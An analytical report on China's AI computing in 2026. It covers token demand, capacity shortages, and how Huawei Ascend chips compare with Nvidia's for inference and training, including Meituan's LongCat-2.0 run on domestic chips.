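The jump between March and June 2026 is so large that the June figure may include tokens that the earlier ones left out. But use had certainly grown. ByteDance's Doubao model alone processed 180 trillion tokens a day in June, more than ten times as many as a year earlier, according to TMTPost's *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion* (2026).

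China's computing capacity grew more slowly than its token use, but still nearly tripled. The industry ministry put AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaFLOPS (2,185 × 10¹⁸ operations a second) at the end of June 2026, 2.8 times as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). Over the same period, the reported number of tokens rose about 17-fold. Taken at face value, these figures mean China processed six times as many tokens per unit of capacity. More efficient models probably contributed, but smaller models, a shift of chips from training to inference, or the change in counting may have as well.

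Lower prices are only one possible reason for the growth in token use. Yicai's *部分国产大模型调用量暴涨6800% 部分大模型词元价格降至国外十分之一* (2026) reports that Feng Wen, chief architect of MiniMax's developer platform, credited lower prices with spreading AI applications and speeding up that growth. Industry representatives also point to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. TechNode explains that agents repeatedly look up information, read it, call tools and process the results. A company that replaces a chatbot with an agent may therefore use many more tokens even if the price stays the same. The national totals do not show how much of the growth came from each cause.

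### Shortages of serving capacity

In July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers to Kimi K3 within days of releasing it. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that the company said two days of demand had brought it close to capacity. Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the leading American models.

Capacity still seemed tight in October, when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. The company lowered the price for developers from 20 to 13 yuan per million input tokens and from 100 to 68 yuan per million output tokens. But Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026) describes complaints from some subscribers paying 199 yuan a month, who nearly reached their limit after a few complex tasks. One developer tested two 699-yuan subscriptions and calculated that the old plan had provided almost twice as much use as the new one. Huxiu cautions that this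 small test may not reflect what other subscribers received.

DeepSeek manages its capacity partly through prices. According to Zhou's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), in August it began charging half as much at quiet times as at busy ones. The discount encourages customers to move work to hours when chips would otherwise sit idle.

Operators also use software to serve more people with the chips they have. One system, Mooncake, assigns some chips to reading users' requests and others to writing the answers, instead of having the same chips do both. Yicai's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) relays a report by the state broadcaster CCTV that this lets the same hardware handle 75% more requests. An operator with a fixed number of requests could therefore use 43% fewer chips. CCTV presented the software as a way to cope with a shortage that China could not quickly fix by adding computing power.

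Only some chips are in short supply. According to the ministry's figures, about 71% of the country's computing capacity was in use in June. Amanda Liang (2026) reports in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* that advanced computing was scarce while some less powerful systems sat underused, partly because of incompatible software and poor scheduling. An executive at a Shanghai computing company made the same point in November, according to Yicai's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. A more efficient model may help an operator use some of these weaker chips, but only if the software runs on them.

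Money also limits how much computing power Chinese companies can obtain. *Z.ai's next growth engine starts where compute scarcity ends* (Li, 2026) reports that Z.ai's computing shortage earlier in 2026 eased after it raised new funds. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* projects that 13 Chinese companies will double their spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), compared with about $800 billion of data-centre investment in the United States. It finds that limited finance and chip shortages both hold spending back.

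The investor Jun Xu told Ngai and Leung that China's problem was weak demand rather than a lack of chips. Xu argued that AI competes with office workers, whose salaries are lower in China, so customers will pay less for it. This is consistent with the token figures, because Chinese users can process enormous numbers of tokens and still pay too little to fund all the chips that developers want. Some developers have responded by charging more. *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) describes leading companies reportedly raising prices in August.

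### What DeepSeek does with its savings

Liang Wenfeng told investors that further price cuts would not increase use of DeepSeek's models much, because everyone could already afford the service. He said the company had set one price high because it feared too much demand, then cut it to a quarter of that level.

Feng's account of MiniMax suggests a stronger response to price, but both could be right, because a price cut can make many new uses worthwhile when the price was high but may hardly matter when it was already very low. Liang's view also fits the rapid growth in tokens if agents caused most of it. The published quotations cannot be used to test his claim because they do not include usage figures from before and after DeepSeek's price cut.

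DeepSeek does not have to pass all its savings on to customers. Liang said that DeepSeek set prices so that new equipment would pay for itself in ten months. Zhou calculates that, if the equipment lasts five years, it brings in six times its cost, a gross margin of about 83%. The Information reported an actual margin of 82.9% for the first seven months of 2026. DeepSeek did lower some prices in September, after a new design let its models' key-value cache fit in a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory.

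If Liang is right about demand, serving customers with less computing would leave DeepSeek with spare chips. He planned to use the saved computing for bigger models, explaining that greater efficiency let the company train and support a larger model with limited computing. A larger model can also cancel much of the saving in inference. K3 has about three times as many active parameters as K2, so each token takes roughly three times as much computation, excluding attention.

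DeepSeek's efficiency did not make Liang want fewer chips either. He told the investors that the company would buy as many as it could at a reasonable price, and that ideally it would spend the new funds within six months.

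## Why is it easier to run a model on Chinese chips than to train one?

Some of DeepSeek's chips come from Huawei. Cunningham reports that Liang told the investors the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Ascend accelerators, which he counted as equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026. The larger one, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. Huawei's chips have handled part of the traffic from V4's paying developers since the first day, according to *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026).

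Training went much worse than inference. In August 2025, news reports said that DeepSeek had tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips without completing a successful run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*.

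### Memory limits inference, and arithmetic limits training

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the active parameters from memory. An ordinary model with 20 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes if each parameter is an 8-bit number. Nvidia's H100 reads about 3,300 gigabytes a second, so it needs 6 milliseconds to read the model once. It needs only about 0.02 milliseconds to do the calculations for one token, and spends the rest of the time waiting for data. Huawei's Ascend 950DT does arithmetic half as fast as the H100 but reads memory slightly faster, so in theory it would generate the same text slightly faster.

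Operators reduce the waiting by serving many people at once, so that the chip reads the parameters once for the whole batch. In this example, the arithmetic would take as long as the reading with about 300 people in the batch on an H100, or about 125 on a 950DT. But the chip must also read a separate key-value cache for each conversation, so memory often remains the limit when conversations are long.

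Before a model writes anything, it processes the user's prompt in a stage called prefill. It can work on all the prompt's tokens together, so it uses each parameter many times for each read from memory, and this stage depends more on arithmetic. Huawei makes two versions of the Ascend 950 to suit prefill and decode, the stage in which the model writes. According to Epoch AI, the 950PR, for prefill, probably uses a slower kind of memory that is easier to obtain in China, while Huawei saves its scarce high-bandwidth memory for the 950DT, which is for decode and training.

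Training is more like prefill because the model learns from whole passages at a time. One training step can cover millions of tokens, so the chip uses each parameter thousands of times. The speed of training therefore depends largely on how fast the chip does arithmetic.

### One fault can stop thousands of chips

A model as large as V4-Pro does not fit on one chip, but a group of chips can serve it without exchanging data with other groups. Cunningham considers Huawei's 384-chip machine about the right size for this. A fleet of 50,000 chips would contain 130 such machines. If one broke down, the operator would lose less than 1% of its capacity and could send that machine's users to another.

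Pre-training is a single job spread across many chips. Each group of chips processes different text and works out how the parameters should change. All the groups must combine their results before any can start the next step. Within a group, the chips exchange intermediate results, since each holds only part of the model. The slowest chip holds up all the others. If one fails, the whole job may stop until engineers replace it and restart from the last saved copy of the model.

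As a made-up example, suppose each chip causes a stoppage once every five years on average. A cluster of 1,000 chips would stop about every 44 hours, but a cluster of 50,000 would stop about every 53 minutes. If the larger cluster lost 20 minutes to each stoppage, it would lose more than a quarter of its time. This is why a fault rate that hardly matters for inference can badly disrupt a large training run.

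### Huawei's chips beside Nvidia's

The figures in this table come mainly from Epoch AI and from *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an earlier comparison by its researchers Blablová and Rahman (2025). Speeds are theoretical maximums in trillions of operations per second. The GB300 combines Nvidia's B300 GPUs with a central processor, and its figures are for one GPU.

| Chip | Year | Memory | Memory bandwidth | 16-bit speed | 8-bit floating-point speed |
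|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 2022 | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 376 | Not supported |
| Ascend 910C | 2024 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 752 | Not supported |
| Ascend 950PR | 2026 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | About 500 | 1,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | About 500 | 1,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 80 GB | 3.3 TB/s | 989 | About 2,000 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2025 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 2,500 | About 5,000 |

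The 16-bit speeds for the 950 are based on the assumption that it works half as fast in 16 bits as in 8, which is the usual ratio. If so, the 950 is slower than the 910C at 16-bit work. It adds support for the 8-bit floating-point format that DeepSeek uses in training, and the DT version also has faster memory.

DeepSeek has run its models on the 910C by converting their parameters to 8-bit integers, which the chip supports. This conversion happens once, after training, and engineers can check the result before anyone uses the model. During training, the numbers keep changing and vary enormously in size, while 8-bit integers are evenly spaced and cover a narrow range. A developer using the 910C would therefore normally train in 16 bits and lose the speed that 8-bit arithmetic offers on Nvidia's chips.

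Theoretical speeds also somewhat overstate Huawei's performance relative to Nvidia's. The 910C has 76% of the H100's theoretical 16-bit speed, but it delivered about 60% of the H100's inference performance in DeepSeek's tests, according to Tom's Hardware.

### How superpods make up for weaker chips

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks into a single machine, called a superpod. Nvidia's comparable system, the GB200 NVL72, links 72 B200 GPUs, the model before the B300. With more than five times as many chips, Huawei's machine has about 1.8 times the 16-bit speed and 2.1 times the total memory bandwidth. leonliao's *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* lists its power draw as about 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for Nvidia's. Huawei's machine therefore uses roughly twice as much electricity per operation.

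The fast links matter most for mixture-of-experts models, which send many tokens between chips. In a newer GB300 NVL72 rack, each GPU can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others in the rack, but only 100 gigabytes a second to GPUs in other racks. A CloudMatrix chip can send 400 gigabytes a second to any of the other 383 chips in its system. Huawei can therefore spread a model's experts over far more chips before the traffic reaches a slower network, so each chip has to store and run fewer experts.

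Huawei's next machine, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is meant to connect 8,192 chips, with deliveries due in the last quarter of 2026. Each chip can send a terabyte a second into the network, but Epoch AI points out that data may reach distant chips more slowly. The machine has eight pods, each with 16 racks of 64 chips, and traffic between pods passes through shared links that can become congested. An operator can avoid much of this congestion by keeping the heaviest communication among neighbouring chips. That is easy when the machine runs separate copies of a model, which barely need to communicate, but much harder when one training job fills the machine. Huawei has not published measurements of the full network's performance.

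### Is one Nvidia chip worth four of Huawei's?

Cunningham tested Liang's four-to-one ratio for the newsletter Tech Buzz China and found that the ratio depends on the work. One GB300 equals about two Huawei chips in memory, three to five in raw arithmetic and inference, and eight to ten in training frontier models.

According to the specifications, a GB300 has twice the memory capacity and twice the memory bandwidth of a 950DT. Cunningham's comparison of theoretical arithmetic speeds in matching number formats gives a ratio of about three to one for the 910C and about five to one for the 950. With 4-bit numbers, which some developers use for inference, the gap widens to 6.75 to one, according to Epoch AI.

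For inference, Cunningham modelled how many tokens whole systems could produce while still answering each user at an acceptable speed. The modelled output of a GB300 was 2.9 to 3.3 times that of a 950DT across V4-Pro, the smaller V4-Flash and Meituan's LongCat-2.0. A rougher check used a public benchmark, in which a rack of 72 GB300s processed about 79 billion tokens a day, or 1.1 billion per chip. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascends running V4-Pro would realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day, or about 190 to 300 million per chip. The GB300 figure is 3.7 to 5.7 times as high, although the benchmark used shorter prompts and software tuned for Nvidia. The Huawei figures in both comparisons are estimates, so the inference ratio is less certain than the memory ratio.

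The training ratio relies on more assumptions. Cunningham assumed 30% utilisation, which Huawei had reported for a carefully tuned run of its Pangu Ultra model on about 6,000 Ascends. Cunningham also assumed that a large Huawei cluster makes progress 40% to 75% of the time and loses the rest to faults, restarts and delays. Under these assumptions, 50,000 950DTs would take about 49 days to pre-train a model the size of Kimi K3, compared with a theoretical five days for 50,000 GB300s.

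The Huawei cluster's 49 days corresponds to chips that each perform 500 trillion operations a second, running at 30% utilisation for three quarters of the time. The Nvidia cluster's five days corresponds to GB300s running at about 44% of their 16-bit speed with no time lost. If the Nvidia cluster also lost a quarter of its time, the ratio would fall from ten to one to about seven to one. If instead the Huawei cluster made progress only 40% of the time, the ratio would rise to 18 to one. The result depends heavily on how much time each cluster loses, which developers rarely publish.

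Four to one is thus a reasonable ratio for planning inference, though it may slightly understate the performance of Huawei's chips. But Liang also used it for training when he estimated that the largest models would need 200,000 Huawei chips. At a ratio between eight to one and ten to one, they would need 400,000 to 500,000.

Huawei also comes closer to Nvidia on the cost of inference. Cunningham estimates that a 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as a GB300, while the older 910C uses three times as much. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, the two chips would provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 would provide 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar.

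DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascend chips could probably serve most of its customers. Cunningham estimates that they could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly run V4-Flash, and that paid demand is 3 to 10 trillion, not counting the free chatbot. This assumes DeepSeek has all 16,000 chips. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that when DeepSeek released V4, it warned that capacity would be limited until Huawei shipped 950PR superpods in large numbers in the second half of the year.

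### Post-training combines both kinds of work

In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers to each task, another program or model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely. Generating and scoring answers are inference, and separate copies of the model can do them independently. Only the adjustment requires the chips to be synchronized. Cunningham notes that most of the time in modern reinforcement learning is spent generating answers.

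DeepSeek's own post-training requires a lot of generated text, both for reinforcement learning and for distillation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, describes how it trained specialist models for different fields, using fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It combined them through on-policy distillation, in which the new model writes answers and learns from how the specialists would have continued them.

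Suppose a reinforcement-learning run takes 100 days on an Nvidia cluster, with 80 days spent generating answers and 20 adjusting the model's parameters. If the same number of Huawei chips took three times as long to generate and nine times as long to adjust, the run would take 420 days, with 240 for generation and 180 for adjustment. That is 4.2 times as long overall, which is much closer to the ratio for inference than to the one for pre-training, but adjustment would take up 43% of the time instead of 20%. A developer with both kinds of chip could generate answers on Huawei's and adjust the parameters on Nvidia's. For that to work well, both would have to calculate nearly the same probabilities for each token, because small differences can make reinforcement learning unstable.

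During fine-tuning, the model generates little or no text. In full-parameter training, where the developer updates every parameter, the chips perform the same steps as in pre-training, but on far less text. In June 2026 a team including Huawei and the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute announced that it had done this with V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, traces the announcement to a social media post by the Shenzhen government. Tom's Hardware objected that the post left out how long the run took and how efficiently it used the chips.

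The institute answered part of this objection in July. Li, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *SLAI T-Rex* that utilisation was 11.67% when they trained V4-Pro with publicly available settings and software, and that they raised it to 34.22%, slightly above the 30% Cunningham assumed. This suggests that well-tuned Ascends can reach ordinary utilisation on a very large model, at least in a cluster of modest size.

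The team specialised the model in operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling deliveries and allocating resources, by training it on documents from the field and then on worked examples. The model's average score on four tests rose from 70.16% to 77.33%. The team did not repeat DeepSeek's post-training, and it left reinforcement learning for future work.

The amount of training was also small. In one stability test, the team trained V4-Flash on 128 processors for 800 steps without an error. Those steps covered at most 840 million tokens, while DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on more than 32 trillion. Developers have reported complete pre-training runs on Chinese chips, which the next section covers.

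### What slowed the Ascends down

Before improving its system for training on Huawei's hardware, the Shenzhen team found that communication took up 52% of the chips' working time. Exchanging tokens between experts accounted for only 8%, which the team credits to the superpod's fast links. The rest of the communication came mostly from combining partial results and passing data between chips that held different layers.

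Limited memory made this worse. The usual method of adjusting parameters stores a precise copy of each one and two running averages, all as 32-bit numbers. For V4-Pro these take up 19 terabytes, while the model itself takes up 1.6 terabytes in 8-bit form. Each processor had 64 gigabytes, apparently because the team counted each half of the two-part 910C as a separate processor. To fit the model, the team first had to split individual layers across four processors, which then constantly exchanged results. It later split the attention layers across only two and moved the 32-bit numbers to ordinary computer memory, fetching each batch of them while the chip worked on the previous one.

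The other problem was software. A chip performs each operation with a small program called a kernel. The kernel that calculates how to adjust V4's sparse attention took 17% of the calculation time, more than any other kernel, but the chip's arithmetic units were mostly idle while it ran because the chip had to find and move scattered pieces of data. Ordinary matrix multiplication, by contrast, kept the matrix units busy about 85% to 95% of the time.

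Some of V4's newer operations had no dedicated Huawei kernel, so the software built them from long chains of simpler operations. One training step launched more than 200,000 kernels, about 40,000 of which only converted numbers from one format to another. The team wrote combined kernels that kept intermediate results on the chip. One of them made the model's activation function almost nine times as fast.

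Inference avoids much of this work because it needs only the calculations that produce the next token. Training also needs a "backward" kernel for each operation, to calculate how the parameters should change. This helps explain why Huawei could offer well-optimised inference for V4 on its release day, while the Shenzhen team got only 11.67% utilisation when it began training the same family of models.

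### Why developers prefer Nvidia's software

Nvidia's CUDA software is more than a decade older than CANN, Huawei's equivalent. In 2025 Blablová and Rahman listed weak software and the shortage of Chinese chips among the main reasons Chinese developers would continue to prefer Western chips for training. Developers often complained that CANN was unstable and poorly documented, that programs crashed, and that few outside tools supported it. Huawei sent engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them move their training code from CUDA.

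DeepSeek's attempt to train R2 reportedly failed because of unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in Huawei's CANN software. Any of these could also slow inference, but if a copy of a finished model fails, the developer can restart it. During training, a communication error can stop the whole cluster, and engineers may have to search thousands of chips for the cause.

Silent errors are even worse, and they occur in Nvidia's software too. Shan and colleagues found that one of Nvidia's inference programs could not handle the size of V4-Pro's layers. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that reported the problem, and for more than a week the program ran normally but produced corrupted text. During inference, someone will eventually notice bad answers, and repairing the software fixes all later ones. In training, the same kind of error can damage the model's parameters, so the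 developer also has to go back to a copy saved before the error began.

Software can improve quickly when engineers concentrate on one model. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, also struggled with V4-Pro at first. Its MI355X chip produced only one or two tokens a second for each user. Within 26 days, AMD's engineers had made the chip more than 100 times as productive, mostly by replacing slow general-purpose code with kernels written for it. AMD's early trouble also shows that CUDA's lead is a problem for American chipmakers as well as Chinese ones. According to Shan and colleagues, only Huawei's and Nvidia's software supported V4 well on its first day. Only Nvidia's software supported V3 and R1 well when DeepSeek released them.

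ChinaTalk's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* describes three parts of Huawei's strategy. Huawei is building its own programming tools and making its chips work better with PyTorch, the most widely used software for training models. Both could help with training. Huawei is also investing in ONNX, a common file format that lets a model trained on one kind of chip run on another. ONNX mainly helps developers train a model on Nvidia's chips and then run it on Huawei's.

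Epoch AI thinks CANN could eventually compete with CUDA, because Nvidia's software became good partly through use. Leading developers pushed it to its limits, and Nvidia fixed the problems they found. Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei, and their shortage of chips gives them a reason to try. But many training problems appear only in very large runs. As long as developers use Huawei's chips mainly for inference, Huawei will find and fix inference problems faster than training problems.

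## Which large models have been trained without Nvidia chips?

On 30 June 2026 Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, released LongCat-2.0, an open-weight model trained from scratch entirely on Chinese chips, using more than 50,000 of them. Other developers had already trained models on Chinese chips, but most of those models were much smaller, and some developers had started from a pre-trained model.

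According to Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active, and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. The number of active parameters varies between 33 and 56 billion because some of the experts return their input unchanged. Meituan introduced these "zero-computation experts" in an earlier model with 560 billion parameters, described in the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025). The router can send easy tokens, such as commas, to these experts, which leaves more computation for harder tokens.

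According to i-SCOOP's *LongCat 2.0 by Meituan pushes trillion-parameter models onto Chinese chips*, Meituan used post-training to create three groups of specialist models, for using tools, reasoning and interacting with users, and then distilled them into one model.

### Checking Meituan's numbers

The rule of thumb for training compute gives:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about three times as much as DeepSeek-V3 took, and a little under half the middle estimate for Kimi K3.

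*训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026) reports that Meituan said the cluster steadily processed more than a trillion tokens a day. At a trillion tokens a day, 35 trillion tokens take 35 days, or 1.75 million chip-days on 50,000 chips. Cunningham reached almost the same total, 1.7 million, by assuming a type of chip and a level of efficiency and calculating how long the run should take. The model card's figure of "millions of accelerator-days" is roughly compatible with both estimates.

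The daily rate also shows how much useful work each chip did:

6 × 48 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP a day

Dividing by the 86,400 seconds in a day and by 50,000 chips gives about 67 trillion operations a second for each of Meituan's chips. By the same method, each of DeepSeek's H800s performed about 340 trillion, or about five times as many, counting only the hours spent on pre-training. (The earlier figure of 330 trillion also included the hours for later stages.)

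However, the two developers probably used different number formats. DeepSeek mostly used 8-bit numbers, which an H800 can theoretically process at about 2,000 trillion operations a second. Meituan has not said which format it used, but the Ascend 910B and 910C do not support 8-bit floating-point numbers. If its chips were 910Bs working in 16 bits, each had a theoretical speed of 376 trillion operations a second, and Meituan achieved about 18% of that, compared with about 17% for DeepSeek. In that case, Meituan got less speed from each chip mainly because its chips were weaker, since it used them about as efficiently as DeepSeek used its own.

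xyzlabs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* relays a Chinese article that puts utilisation higher, at above 30%. Both figures could be right if the cluster made progress only 60% of the time, or if the higher figure includes attention and other work that the rule of thumb leaves out. Throughput may also have been well above a trillion tokens a day.

### Faults and silent errors

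To keep hardware faults from stopping the training job, Meituan's engineers improved how the system handled errors in HCCL, Huawei's software for passing data between chips. They also let the job shrink when chips failed and grow again later, and automated the recovery. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's launch post, adds that the system automatically identified faults and rerouted traffic. Engineers put repaired links back into use only after a stress test.

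According to 杨, these measures cut the daily fault rate by more than 70%. The hypothetical cluster in the previous section stopped every 53 minutes and lost 20 minutes each time. With 70% fewer stoppages, it would run for almost three hours between them, and the share of time lost would fall from 27% to about 10%. Meituan did not publish its starting fault rate, so its real saving is unknown. Cunningham attributes the 70% figure to Huawei, not to Meituan.

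Chips can also produce wrong results without stopping. If a single bit flips in memory, a small number can become an enormous one, and the error spreads to every chip when the chips combine their results. An engineer could look for such errors by running a calculation twice, but two correct runs can also differ slightly because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. For example, in arithmetic with three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

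Thousands of processors adding numbers in whatever order they arrive will therefore give slightly different totals each time. Meituan wrote deterministic versions of its operations, which always add in the same order. The same inputs then give the same result down to the last bit, so any difference between two runs points to a fault. The team compared runs this way, and also checked the parameters and used a system to detect flipped bits.

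Meituan also changed the order of additions to make the totals more accurate. If a chip adds a million small numbers to one running total, the total eventually grows so large that rounding erases the small numbers. Meituan's chips added the numbers in pairs, then added those sums in pairs, and so on, which kept the numbers being added similar in size. The company used higher precision for calculations in the most sensitive parts of the model.

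Meituan says it completed pre-training with "no rollbacks or irrecoverable loss spikes". A loss spike is a sudden jump in the model's prediction error, and a rollback is a return to an earlier copy of the model to undo the damage. The statement probably does not cover ordinary restarts after hardware faults, which are hard to avoid in a cluster of this size.

### Training with little memory

Meituan named memory as a major constraint, writing in its launch post that its chips had "significantly less per-device memory than an H800" (quoted in Nugraha, 2026, *LongCat 2.0*). An H800 has 80 gigabytes. The finished model takes up 3.55 terabytes in 16-bit form. If each chip had 64 gigabytes, one copy would fill 56 of them, leaving no room for the intermediate results and running averages that training also needs.

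Meituan saved memory in several ways:

- Many systems keep a full set of the running averages on each group of chips. Meituan split one set among the groups.
- The chips discarded some intermediate results and calculated them again when they needed them, which takes extra time but frees memory.
- When a chip was about to run out, the software automatically moved data elsewhere.
- The router sent padding, the meaningless tokens that fill up short texts, to the experts that do nothing.

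The model's design also helped. About 135 billion of its parameters form a table of vectors for sequences of up to five tokens. The model looks up entries in this table instead of calculating them, so these parameters need memory but almost no arithmetic. Meituan devised a separate method for dividing the table among the chips. In its experiments, adding 135 billion parameters as experts instead of as a table brought almost no improvement.

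Attention was harder to adapt because the 2,048 tokens that DeepSeek's sparse attention selects can be anywhere in the text. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how poorly this suited Meituan's accelerators. Each processor core can fetch about 50 blocks of data from memory at once, but fetching one token's record involves only three, and only 75% of the data in those three is useful. The chip therefore reached about 4.5% of its maximum memory speed (3/50 × 75%). During training, cores also had to wait for one another when they tried to update the same places in memory.

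The Meituan researchers fixed half of the selection in advance. The model always attends to the first 16 tokens and the most recent 1,024, which are adjacent in memory, and chooses only the rest. Pairs of neighbouring layers also share one selection. This made an attention layer train 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast as with DeepSeek's method.

Meituan tested the new attention on two smaller models. The smaller one averaged 59.0 on a set of long-text tasks, compared with 58.5 with full attention. Choosing more of the selection in advance, or sharing one selection among four layers, made the model worse at finding facts in long texts. The new attention made it practical for Meituan to train LongCat-2.0 on texts of up to a million tokens.

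Meituan grouped its machines into superpods of up to 48, which Cunningham reports raised training throughput by about 30%. The launch post puts the gain from all the team's optimisations at more than 35% over a "naive implementation", while 杨 reports that utilisation rose 1.5-fold. These figures presumably use different baselines, which Meituan has not explained.

### Which chips did Meituan use?

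Meituan has not named the chip or its maker. Its Chinese announcement called the chips domestic, but Nugraha notes that the English launch post calls them only "AI ASICs" (chips designed for AI). Meituan's use of HCCL strongly suggests that the chips are Huawei's, because that software is made for Huawei's Ascend processors.

Based on memory, Cunningham rules out the Ascend 910C (128 gigabytes) and the 950 series (at least 112), and concludes that Meituan used the older 910B (64 gigabytes) or something similar. The dates also count against the 950DT, which Huawei planned for late 2026. LongCat-2.0 was already in use by about late April, when it appeared as Owl Alpha on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

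Many commentators nevertheless name the 910C, and they may be right. Each of the 910C's two halves, called dies, has its own 64 gigabytes of memory, according to *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for Huawei's machines. Meituan may have counted each die as a device, as the Shenzhen team apparently did. The size of Meituan's superpods also fits the 910C. Meituan says they have up to 48 servers, and *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) gives the same number for Huawei's 910C superpod.

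The memory limit therefore suggests a 64-gigabyte processor, which could be a 910B or half of a 910C. The two have the same theoretical speed, so the estimate of 18% utilisation holds for both. But if Meituan counted each half of a 910C as a chip, its "50,000 chips" were about 25,000 complete 910Cs. The 910B and 910C are both Chinese designs, though Ascend chips can contain foreign parts.

Meituan has also not published the exact length of the run, the number of faults or the time it lost to saving and reloading the model. It released a launch post and a model card but no full technical report on LongCat-2.0.

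### LongCat-2.0 against US models

This table gives some of the results Meituan published in June. SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench test programming, BrowseComp tests web search, and FORTE tests office work. The last three rows cover following instructions, competition mathematics and advanced science questions.

| Test | LongCat-2.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
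| SWE-bench Pro | 59.5 | 69.2 | 57.3 | 58.6 | 54.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.3 | 84.8 | 77.8 | – | 76.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.8 | 78.9 | – | 73.8 | 70.7 |
| BrowseComp | 79.9 | 84.3 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 85.9 |
| FORTE | 73.2 | 77.2 | 73.2 | 77.8 | 70.3 |
| IFEval | 90.0 | 86.0 | 92.2 | 95.0 | 96.1 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 81.8 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 79.5 | 90.0 |
| GPQA-diamond | 88.9 | 92.4 | 91.3 | 93.6 | 94.3 |

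LongCat-2.0 was about as good at programming as Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but well behind Claude Opus 4.8. It was weaker at searching the web and at science. Small differences mean little because Meituan ran its own model's tests and took most of the rivals' programming scores from their developers' reports. Meituan also corrected some faulty SWE-bench tasks. Nugraha points out that the comparison leaves out other open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's and Moonshot's.

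Other evidence puts the model somewhat lower. Cunningham cites third-party benchmarks that rank it near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nemotron 3 Ultra, which were not the strongest American models. One user who had processed 3.6 billion tokens with Owl Alpha found it good at making a plan and sticking to it, though less clever than the leading models. Another said it did not follow prompts. It handled about 10 trillion tokens a month on OpenRouter, but it was free to use.

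These results say little about the chips, since the same calculations would give nearly the same model on Nvidia's hardware.

### Huawei's Pangu models

Huawei trains its own models, partly to show customers that Ascend chips can do it. Two of them have similar names. Pangu Ultra, from April 2025, is an ordinary "dense" model that uses all of its 135 billion parameters for every token. Huawei reported training it on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend processors. The formula gives:

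6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is slightly more than LongCat-2.0 took, although LongCat-2.0 has 12 times as many parameters. By this measure, Huawei had completed a run of the same size more than a year earlier, with a sixth as many processors. Huawei reported utilisation of more than 50%. At 50%, 8,192 processors as fast as the 910B would need about 80 days for the run.

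Huawei's next model, Pangu Ultra MoE, is harder to train efficiently than a dense model because it has to send tokens to experts on other chips. It has 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active, and Huawei trained it on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Before training, Huawei's engineers simulated many designs to find one that suited the hardware. They raised utilisation from 18.9% to 30%, the figure Cunningham later used in his estimates.

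Huawei also reported that this run processed 1.46 million tokens a second, which provides a check on Meituan's numbers. By the formula, each processor performed about 57 trillion useful operations a second, close to the 67 trillion for LongCat-2.0. That rate is about 15% of the 910B's theoretical speed, half the utilisation Huawei reported, and the figures for LongCat-2.0 show the same mismatch. This makes it more likely that the developers count work the formula omits, such as attention, or that they used a slower version of the chip, and less likely that Meituan's cluster was idle 40% of the time.

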